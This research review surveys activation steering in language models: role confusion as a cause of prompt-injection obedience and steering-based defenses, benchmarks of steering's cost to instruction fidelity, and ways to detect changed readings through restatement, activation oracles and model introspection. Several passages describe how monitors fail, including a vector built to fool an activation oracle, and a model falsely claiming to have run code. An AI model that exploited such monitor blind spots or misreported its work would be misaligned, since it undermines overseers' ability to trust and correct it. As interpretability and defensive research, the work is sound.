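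Researchers can test whether role confusion makes a model obey injected commands by keeping the text fixed and steering the activations along the role direction. If it does, making an injected command less user-like should make the model less likely to follow it. Russinovich reports that steering along the axis between user and tool changed how often gpt-oss-20b followed injections, but not how often Qwen3-30B did.

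The 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, so both experiments support the causal account for that model. Qwen3-30B also represented most mislabeled user text as the user's, but changing that signal didn't change its obedience. Finding role confusion in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the confusion explains the model's behavior. The steering might have missed the part of the role information that Qwen3-30B uses, but until someone finds that part, it is at least as plausible that this model obeys regardless of whose text it thinks it is reading.

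### Edits that stop the model from obeying

Yu and colleagues also steered along a role direction, which they built by subtracting the average activations for commands to process from those for commands to carry out. Their edit acts only when the activations h lie further along this direction d than they do on average for harmless prompts:

h′ = h − λ × max(0, h · d − harmless average) × d

At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 46% to 26% and left accuracy on harmless tasks unchanged. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

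The edit's strength, λ, was 32. A value of 1 would bring the activations back to the harmless average, so 32 pushes them past it by 31 times their original distance from it. Shih and colleagues found that function vectors far larger than the model's natural changes could alter answers without recreating the natural state. An edit this strong could likewise stop the model from obeying without correcting its information about who is speaking.

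Another test suggests that the direction represents more than the role. The model had to choose between a weather tool and a calculator. Yu and colleagues took the activations from a request for the weather and copied only their component along the role direction into a request for a calculation. In layers 18 to 22, this switched the choice of tool in 82–98% of cases, while copying everything except that component switched it in 4–7%. Both prompts were genuine user requests that needed different tools, so at those layers the direction must also carry some information about the choice of tool.

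In layers 8 to 16, the same edit never changed the tool, although a probe could already identify the role of a command. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3-4B. A probe could detect an attack in the prompt from the early layers, but interventions on the activations before layer 19 rarely changed whether the model complied. This is consistent with the model detecting the attack and complying anyway. However, the attacks were in the user's own messages and went against the developer's instructions, so there was no disguised source for the model to misidentify. Detecting an attack is also different from identifying who wrote it.

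Russinovich's defense steers the model away from following embedded instructions, without addressing what the model takes their source to be. Its steering direction is the average difference in activations between paired episodes that differ only in whether the model follows an embedded instruction. While the model processes tool output, the defense subtracts this direction from the activation at every token and rescales the result to the activation's original length. It does this for all tool output, so it doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool.

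Across five open models, the defense cut attack success rates from 21–100% to 0–17%. The models kept 93–100% of their performance on harmless tasks, but lost more on some that required reasoning about the steered text. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it made four of the models follow injections more often. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 13.5% to 55.8%. The fifth model already followed every injection. Subtracting the direction improves instruction fidelity here because it keeps the model on the user's task.

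Since the direction comes from the model's behavior, it could represent a mistake about where the instruction came from, a willingness to obey it, or both. Russinovich blended this behavioral direction with the role direction for gpt-oss-20b, but it worked best alone for Qwen3-30B.

The defense was weaker against attacks that leave the user's task in place and change one detail, such as the recipient of an email the user wanted to send. With these attacks, the tested probes couldn't predict from the retrieved text whether the model would comply, only once the model was writing the altered detail. If the model were misreading where the attacker's text came from, that should be detectable earlier, when it processes the text, so these attacks may work in some other way.

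Yu and colleagues found another sign that no single role signal controls whether a model obeys a text. After they removed the part of the activations that identified the text's source, such as a tool or the model's stored memory, a probe could still identify the text's role. But edits that protected the model from attacks through one source worked poorly against attacks through the others.

### When the developer and the user disagree

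The developer's instructions, in the system prompt, are supposed to take priority over the user's, but models often follow the user instead. Role confusion may be part of the reason. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that gpt-oss-20b represents text as belonging to the system mainly when it comes early. A correctly labeled system prompt that began at token 100 scored 5% as system text, while unlabeled text at the start scored close to 100%.

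They also used the balance between the "system" and "user" scores to predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. On 160 prompts, this prediction had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for one based on prompt length. So the represented role has some bearing on which instruction the model follows, but leaves many of its choices unexplained.

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) studied conflicts between system and user instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the system prompt asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Zeng compared these conflicts with ones inside a single user message, where one instruction had social backing, such as the support of most professionals in a survey.

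For each conflict, Zeng calculated how far the model's attention to each instruction raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token. In about 26% of the conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed that score in opposite directions. The system's instruction supported the chosen token in only about 11% of those cases, compared with 72% for instructions with majority backing. The system's instruction evidently still affected the computation when it lost, so the model hadn't just overlooked it. This looks more like obeying the wrong speaker than missing the system prompt's request, although the calculation doesn't measure whether the model identified the speakers correctly.

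Zeng then tried to use Llama's deference to majority opinion to make the model obey the system prompt. The steering vector was the average activation for conflicts with majority backing minus the average for conflicts between system and user. Zeng concludes that adding this vector strengthened instruction following regardless of which role gave the instruction.

The evidence is a case study with one question, about the capital of China. When the system prompt required fewer than 5 words and the user required more than 30, strong steering shortened the answer. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, steering shortened it again. Steering clearly didn't make the model follow the system prompt over the user, since the system prompt then required the longer answer. But a vector that only makes replies shorter would produce the same results, which would then be pushed answers. In the first arrangement,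 a random vector of the same length also shortened the reply at high strengths.

Conflicts over language would be a better test, and Zeng's dataset includes some. If the system prompt asks for French and the user asks for Spanish, a vector that strengthens obedience to the system prompt should produce French, and Spanish if the instructions are swapped. A vector that strengthens instruction following in general should make the model use either language more reliably, regardless of which role asked for it. A vector that pushes the model toward short replies would have neither effect.

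## How much does steering reduce fidelity to the instruction?

A developer can check a steered model by comparing its replies with the prompts, without looking inside the model. Usually another language model rates how strongly each reply shows the steered trait, how relevant it is to the prompt, and how fluent it is. Relevance is the rating closest to instruction fidelity, but a reply can be relevant without doing what the user asked.

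### Scoring a steered reply

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set a pattern that several later benchmarks follow. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards hundreds of concepts, such as "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", while the models answered everyday instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

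overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. Suppose a developer steers a model towards sailing, and a user asks what f(3, 4) returns when f multiplies its inputs. These invented replies would get roughly the following ratings:

| Reply | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing beats a calm sea and a fair wind." | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
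| "It returns 12." | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "It returns 12, so hoist the mainsail!" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "It returns 7, so hoist the mainsail!" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A plain average gives the first reply two-thirds of the available marks, although it ignores the question. The harmonic mean gives that reply zero, but it also gives zero to the second reply, which does exactly what the user asked. A low overall score therefore doesn't prove that steering reduced fidelity. To show that, the developer needs to compare the relevance rating alone with the unsteered model's.

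The last reply gets full marks even though its answer is wrong, because none of the three ratings covers correctness. Wu and colleagues told the judge to "focus solely on the degree of relatedness in terms of topic".

One of their sample replies scored well despite straying far from the instruction, which was to explain natural selection and its role in evolution. Steered towards positive sentiments, the larger Gemma model replied, "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described an event with enthusiastic attendees. It seems to have interpreted natural selection as an event, although steering that only made celebratory words more likely might have produced similar text. The judge gave the reply 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2, compared with an average of 0.19 for that steering method.

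### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting the models to bring in the concept worked better than steering them. Prompting averaged an overall score of 0.89, compared with 0.24 for a difference of means and 0.54 for ReFT-r1, a trained vector that was the best steering method in the comparison. Raising the steering strength lowered relevance for every steering method.

Later work has questioned parts of this ranking but kept the ratings. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can do better than AxBench suggested, but it uses the same harmonic mean. *MAxBench* (2026) adds a fourth rating for how much of a concept's range the replies cover. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested minimum ratings for both relevance and fluency. At a minimum of 1.7 out of 2, there was no concept on which every method passed, and the stricter thresholds hurt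 the most effective methods the most.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, the broadest comparison. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on eleven kinds of side effect. Any steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt written for it also caused more side effects on average. This held for more than 99% of random weightings of the eleven measures, and for about 90% of those that put most of the weight on a few measures.

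The table shows some results for the smaller Gemma model, as changes from the unsteered model on the 0–2 scale. A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM*, adjusts steering strength at each token. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a vector from a description of the concept.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
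| Same fixed prompt for every concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

For 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, relevance fell further when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than when they were in English. The steered concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, so a developer who checked only for that concept wouldn't notice the extra loss of relevance.

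Some of the lost relevance comes from the design of the test. The fixed prompt instructs the model to include the concept even when it is unrelated to the question. The example replies used to build the vectors came from a model given similar instructions. Steering towards a trait that fits almost any answer, such as politeness, might reduce relevance less.

The ratings are also imprecise, so small differences between methods may mean little. Yang and colleagues report that in AxBench's own check, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of five people, who agreed with one another about as well (0.57).

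### Which behaviors cost the most?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found much larger losses. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies' relevance and coherence from 0 to 100. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models they prompted instead. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. They conclude that steered models often stopped responding to the prompt and only displayed the steered behavior.

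These averages cover all trials, including those at strengths where relevance and coherence approached zero, so a developer who chose the strength carefully would probably lose less. One of the 50 behaviors was hallucination, which the relevance rating penalizes, so a lower score for that behavior was partly the aim.

How well steering produced the behavior itself depended on the kind of behavior:

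| Kind of behavior | Trait score, steered Llama | Trait score, prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a model's general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This explanation is plausible for Marie Curie, but it doesn't fully fit their results. When they varied the steering strength, personas reached some of the highest trait scores, while personality traits peaked lower. The ranking in the table may therefore depend on which strengths it includes.

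### How strong is too strong?

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how steering strength affected 1.4 million replies from three models with up to 3 billion parameters. A judge classified each reply as under-steered, successful or over-steered. For example, if the developer wants emojis and the user asks what machine learning is, a plain explanation is under-steered, an explanation with emojis is successful, and a string of emojis is over-steered.

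As steering strength increased, under-steered replies became rarer and over-steered ones more common, and successes were most common at intermediate strengths. Averaged over all the strengths tested, only 11–23% of replies were successes. The success rate was lowest, at 7–15%, for simple text features such as emojis or capital letters. Users often ask for this kind of feature, and a prompt may be a better way to get it.

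No single steering strength works for every concept and model. The range of strengths that worked was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. With one method, Llama needed less than a twentieth of the strength that the other two models needed. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome of steering from activations during the first few tokens of a reply, and it identified 87–93% of over-steered replies. When they used it to choose which strengths to try, they found a working strength almost as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as much text.

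The usable range may also shrink as models grow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tried to make Gemma 3 models misidentify a bird, and defines the range as the steering strengths at which a model gives the wrong answer but can still solve simple coding problems. The range was narrower in larger models for this question and, among the three smaller models, for two others about a capital city and a planet. The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, in which case other kinds of steering may be unaffected. One commenter, using a different method that steers through the weights, reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

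AxBench gives only slight support for a narrowing range. When Wu and colleagues steered a little before the middle of the model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 in both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. When they steered about three-quarters of the way through, it scored 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger one. In SteerScope, A-PSR expressed concepts slightly more strongly in the larger model, with almost the same side effects. The clearest change was in prompting, whose AxBench score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, so steering fell further behind prompting even where its own score didn't drop. All of these models are small by current standards, and the largest models in use today could behave differently.

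### Forecasting the side effects

Within the usable range, steering one behavior still changes others. Ong and colleagues measured these changes at strengths that didn't produce degenerate text. For each steered behavior, they generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths, and a judge scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. They then fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt and measured behavior:

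slope = Σ(α − average α) × score ÷ Σ(α − average α)²

Suppose the strengths α are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the average scores for taking initiative are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1, so the score rises by 0.4 points over the whole range. The average slope across all prompts is one entry in what Ong and colleagues call a cross-effect matrix.

Steering one behavior significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random vector. In the smallest model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering for detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

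About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse. Such a shift can reduce fidelity to the instruction even when the reply stays on topic. For example, a model that a developer has steered towards initiative may return a detailed plan when the user asked for one sentence.

Some pairs of behaviours also affected each other in opposite directions. Steering the same model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects in these pairs.

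For their forecasts, Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to learn a matrix W, which estimates how a change to the activations will look four or five layers later, and a probe for each behavior. The forecast for steering behavior i and measuring behavior j is:

predicted effect = (W × steering vector i) · probe j

For the tenth of side effects that this method ranked highest, it predicted the direction correctly 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking effects. Its rankings had correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones, though cosine similarity did worse (0.14 to 0.28). A developer could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

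### When steering improves fidelity

Steering can also help a model do what the user asked. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) built vectors for individual instructions by comparing a model's activations with and without the instruction in the prompt. They report that adding these vectors helped models meet requirements on format, length and wording, whether or not the prompt stated them.

Steering improves instruction fidelity only when the prompt states the requirement. If a user never asked for lowercase letters, a vector that produces them reflects what the developer wants. *Steer Like the LLM* repeated some of this work on format instructions from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. Without the instruction or steering, four models met the required format only about 7–12% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for steering to look effective.

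In SteerScope, weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, including scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Reversing the vectors removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vectors' direction and didn't come from just any small disturbance to the model.

Function vectors have an especially good record. Across Nadaf's 12 tasks and six models, average accuracy with the vector fell below the unsteered model's in at most 1% of cases, and the typical gain was 25 to 41 percentage points. The test conditions favored the vectors, because Nadaf reported results at the best strength and layer for each one. Each vector also matched the prompt's task, so it was likely to help, as a vector for opposites would when the user asks for an opposite.

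Even so, an average can hide individual failures, as Nadaf acknowledges. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. If steering fixes 35 of its mistakes but spoils 5 of its correct answers, accuracy rises to 80% despite the 5 new errors. Such failures can be much more common than in this example. Tan and colleagues found that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs in some datasets.

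### What can a developer claim?

Relevance ratings catch incoherent replies and replies that abandon the question. They are much worse at catching replies to a misread request, because the misread request usually has the same topic as the original. Suppose that, of 100 replies, 5 are incoherent and 20 answer a slightly different question. A judge that considers only the topic could rate 95 of them relevant, although only 75 did what the user asked. The same problem arises when rating edited models, since a reply that gives the Eiffel Tower's location instead of its color is still about the tower.

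SteerScope partly makes up for this with tests that have known answers, such as school mathematics. If accuracy drops, steering could have changed how the model read the question, pushed it toward a particular answer or made its arithmetic worse. In multiple-choice tests, steering could also have made the model favor one letter. Programs that check whether a response follows instructions can miss a misunderstood request because they check only some requirements. For example, a poem about dogs can pass a check for lowercase letters even if the user wanted one about cats.

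If steered replies are as relevant and fluent as unsteered ones, a developer can claim that steering didn't cause obvious breakdown or draw the model off topic. The claim should specify the model, steering strength and languages tested. The developer shouldn't claim on this basis that the model still answers the questions users ask.

To support that stronger claim, the developer needs questions for which a likely misreading would give a different answer. With the multiplying function, 3 and 4 are useful inputs, but 2 and 2 are not, because adding them also gives 4. The developer should also compare the steered and unsteered answers to each question and count the ones that got worse, because gains on other questions could hide them in an average.

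If there are no new failures on 300 independent test questions, the true rate of new failures on similar questions could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. A system that answers a million such questions a day could then have up to about 10,000 new failures daily.

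## How can a changed reading be detected when the right answer is unknown?

Before release, a developer can test a steered model on questions with known answers, but most questions that users ask after release don't have known answers. If a user asks for a summary of a contract, the developer has no correct summary to compare with the reply, and a fluent summary of the wrong clause looks like any other reply.

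The developer still has the user's prompt, the model's activations and usually the model as it was before the change. Several checks use these without needing the right answer.

### Asking the model to restate the request

The easiest check is to ask the steered model what the user wants, then compare its answer with the prompt. If the model writes that f adds its inputs but the prompt defines f with a multiplication sign, a person or a program can flag the mismatch.

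This check can fail if the model only copies the prompt. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first reported by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey added a vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the tokens of a sentence. At moderate strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 could often repeat the sentence word for word. When asked instead what word it was thinking about, it could also name something close to the added word. So a model can repeat a prompt exactly even when an intervention has changed other information at the same tokens. A steered model might quote the line "return x * y" perfectly and still add x and y instead of multiplying them.

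The model may also repeat the altered request as if it were the user's, for example "You asked for the sum of 3 and 4." Readers can catch the error by comparing this with the prompt, but it falsely reassures those who don't check. Asking the model to check may not help, because while steering stays on, it rereads the prompt through the same altered activations.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how that could go wrong. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for that word at earlier tokens, Claude accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. A vector for a different word didn't have the same effect. Similarly, if steering leads a model to answer 7, the model might confirm that it meant 7.

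A restatement can also be too vague to help. "You want to know what f returns" is true whether the model is multiplying or adding. It is better to ask about each part of the request separately, and to ask for a consequence the model can't copy from the prompt, such as the value of f(0, 9), which is 0 if f multiplies and 9 if it adds.

Researchers don't seem to have measured how often restatements expose a changed reading. The closest evidence comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which asked Qwen3.6-27B about its own misbehavior, such as lying under pressure or cheating on software tests. In one case, the model falsely claimed to have run some code and stood by the claim when the user asked. Across five sets of tests, its answers about itself scored 0.776 (chance is 0.5), while a different model that had only the transcript scored 0.828. None of these tests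 involved steering, but they suggest that a model's own account is a weak check even without it.

A correct restatement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The steered Qwen model that accurately described a request for "Baby Shark" still set the volume to 100.

### Running the model twice

A developer can usually run the same prompt with and without the steering vector and compare the replies. To make the same comparison after a knowledge edit, they need a copy of the original weights. For prompt injection, they can run the prompt with and without the suspect text, as TaskTracker does to compute its activation deltas.

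Running the same prompt with and without steering can catch changes that the developer didn't think to look for. In the multiplication example, the unsteered model answers 12 and the steered one answers 7, which is enough to justify a closer look. But the comparison can't show which answer is right, since the unsteered model also makes mistakes and the developer may have added the steering vector to correct them. It also can't show whether steering changed how the model read the request or pushed it directly toward a different answer.

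Real replies are harder to compare because models choose tokens partly at random, which can make two runs differ even without steering. Suppose the developer runs each version 20 times. If the unsteered model answers 12 in 19 runs and the steered model answers 7 in 18, chance is not a plausible explanation. A single pair of differently worded summaries is much weaker evidence. For long replies, another model could list the claims in each, so that a difference in tone isn't counted as a difference in content.

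All this multiplies the computation needed, so a developer might do it only for a random sample of requests or for those where a mistake would be serious.

Comparing activations instead of replies could reveal changes that don't reach the output. But the activations will always differ, because the developer has added a vector to them. The developer therefore needs a way to interpret how this difference affects the later layers.

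### Translating activations into words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model it examines, with extra training. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, software adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own early activation h, after rescaling v to the length of h:

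h′ = h + (length of h) × v ÷ (length of v)

If h is (0, 5) and v is (30, 40), v has a length of 50. Rescaling it to length 5 gives (3, 4), so h′ is (3, 9).

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the recorded tokens. Although none of the activations in training came from an altered model, the oracles could recover some information that fine-tuning had put into a model and that didn't appear in the prompt.

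| What the oracle had to identify | Model examined | Oracle's accuracy | Best other interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word the model hints at but never says | Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 4% |
| A hidden instruction, encoded in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 52% |
| Facts about invented people | Three open models | about 14% | not compared |
| Facts about invented people | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | not compared |

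These tests are hard, and identifying "add" or "multiply" from a prompt that contains the program should be easier. But an oracle usually gives an answer even without good grounds for one. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guessed wrong because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check. It also describes a partial remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree.

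Asking the oracle to choose between two options avoids generic answers, but the order of the options may affect the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results. A developer could do the same with "adding or multiplying".

An oracle can also take the difference between two sets of activations as input. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same harmless prompt. The oracle could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as a method designed for that purpose.

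Applying this to steering has two pitfalls. At the layer where the developer adds the vector, the difference is just the vector, so the oracle would describe what the developer put in. A later layer is more informative because the model has processed the vector by then. Rescaling also discards the size of the difference. The oracle receives the same input for (0.03, 0.04) as for (30, 40), so its description can't distinguish a trivial change from one that dominates the computation.

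In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to read activations without asking a question about them. One model describes an activation in English, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the activation differences between models that hide a secret word and the original models, and recovered the word for most of the models that hid one.

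A description can help rebuild an activation without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that descriptions for three Claude models preserved about 60–80% of the variation in their activations, but notes that this score compares vectors and doesn't check the text's claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a case in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), the usual training makes descriptions better for predicting a model's behavior but also adds more unsupported details. The paper proposes a different training objective that limits this increase in unsupported details.

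### False alarms and blind spots

The post *Dreaming Vectors* describes a vector that makes an oracle report a concept without steering the model towards it. Its author asked an oracle for Gemma 2 9B which group of animals the model was thinking about, then used gradient descent to turn a random vector into one that made the oracle more than 99% likely to answer "bird". When the author added this vector to Gemma and asked for five animals, Gemma listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren.

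The author then repeated the search with a penalty for changing Gemma's final activations. The new vector worked just as well on the oracle, but Gemma now listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, its reply became repetitive but still contained no birds.

The second search worked reliably only for this concept, and finding the vector took a deliberate search. Still, the result clearly shows that an oracle's answer can differ from the model's reading, which consists only of information that later layers use. The opposite failure, where a vector steers the model towards birds but the oracle reports nothing unusual, would be worse for a monitor. The post suggests looking for such a vector but doesn't attempt it.

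Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, did find missed concepts in oracles trained on altered models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without saying it, then trained oracles on those copies. In the clearest case, oracles did worst when trained on a copy with the same secret word, although we might expect that training to help. They named the word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with other secret words and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen.

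A probe could still find the word inside the oracle when the oracle failed to name it. Apparently, the oracle had learned to leave out something that was present throughout its training. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test steering, but a steering vector that is always on would also be present in every training example. A developer should therefore train the oracle on the original model, without the vector.

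*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* got its best results by having the model itself play a third role in the conversation, called the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. Training rewarded the observer for answers that matched the assistant's actual behavior. The table shows average scores on the same five sets of tests as before.

| Method | What it has access to | Score |
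|---|---|---|
| Asking the assistant | Its own activations | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | Recorded activations | 0.796 |
| Separate model as monitor | The transcript | 0.828 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | Its own activations | 0.864 |
| Observer | The assistant's activations and weights | 0.907 |

Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer seems to benefit from sharing the assistant's weights. But sharing weights could be a weakness when the developer has steered the model. If the observer processes the prompt with the vector still applied, it may conclude that the user asked for a sum, just as the assistant did. The researchers tested ordinary misbehavior, not steering, so we don't know how much this would matter.

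### Does the model notice the vector?

Lindsey also tested whether Claude could detect an added vector. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. The vectors represented 50 random words and were added about two-thirds of the way through the layers. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, then identified the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector.

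A report from Claude would therefore be good evidence of an injection, but silence means little. Suppose half of all requests are steered, and the model reports 20% of those and none of the others. When it reports nothing, the chance that the request was steered drops only from 50% to 44%:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

Claude sometimes denied detecting anything even though the vector visibly affected its reply. With a vector for "ocean", it said that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. Claude also rarely noticed a vector unless it was told about the experiment. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the vector.

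Later work found the same ability in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reported no false alarms in 30 trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model, but the models often detected an injection and named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detecting an injection and naming its concept rely on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma 3 27B, with naming in later layers. These naming errors limit the use of such reports for monitoring. A developer who is steering a model already knows that there is a vector and needs to know how it changed the model's reading of the request, and the models often get this wrong.

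Models may detect more than their answers show. Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% when the researchers removed its refusal direction, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a Qwen model, but these signs weakened in the final layers. Adding a document that argued AI introspection was possible raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

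A model can answer "yes" without having detected the steering. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, the steering vector also made "yes" more likely in answer to unrelated questions, by enough to explain all of the apparent detection. Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude and found no such increase. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by asking the model to choose one of ten positions or "none".

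In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injected vector, in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections. They couldn't reliably tell an injection from such a prompt even when given both as options, so they may only detect that something is odd. A monitor based on these reports could raise an alarm whenever a user writes an unusual prompt.

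Training makes detection much more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report added vectors. On concepts absent from the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on clean prompts. But the training only worked for vectors similar to those it used. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of vectors computed with the usual difference of means but 1% of those computed with principal component analysis, another standard method.

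The trained models were also easier to steer. Vectors for wrong answers succeeded 39.6% of the time in the trained Gemma, up from 14.1% in the original. Training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. With a weaker version of the training, the model could still detect steering and lost less accuracy. But a model can report that it is being steered and still give the answer the steering favors.

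Steered models occasionally recover without being asked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question. With a vector for body positions, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation. It restarted and gave a better answer in 3.8% of steered replies, or 14.8% when the prompt told it to stop if it noticed itself going off topic. Models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

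The text itself seems to prompt most of these restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. When a model adds instead of multiplying, its reply stays on topic, so the text contains much less to prompt a correction.

### Searching for changes nobody predicted

These checks all work better if the developer already suspects a particular misreading. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method for finding differences between a model and its altered version without deciding in advance what to look for.

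1. They group prompts by meaning and give every prompt to both models. Grouping helps to find differences that recur across similar prompts.
2. For each group, a language model compares about 20 pairs of replies and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. A second language model gets the hypothesis and a new reply from the same group, without being told which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the hypothesis's description of one model rather than the other. A statistical test then checks whether the scores separate the two models.
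4. They correct for the number of hypotheses. If they tested 50 false hypotheses at the usual 5% level, two or three would pass by chance.

For the correction, they sort the m hypotheses by p-value, smallest first, and find the largest k for which

p-value of hypothesis k ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ m

They then accept the first k hypotheses. With 50 hypotheses, the limit is 0.001 for the first and 0.02 for the twentieth. On average, this should keep false discoveries to about 5% of the accepted hypotheses.

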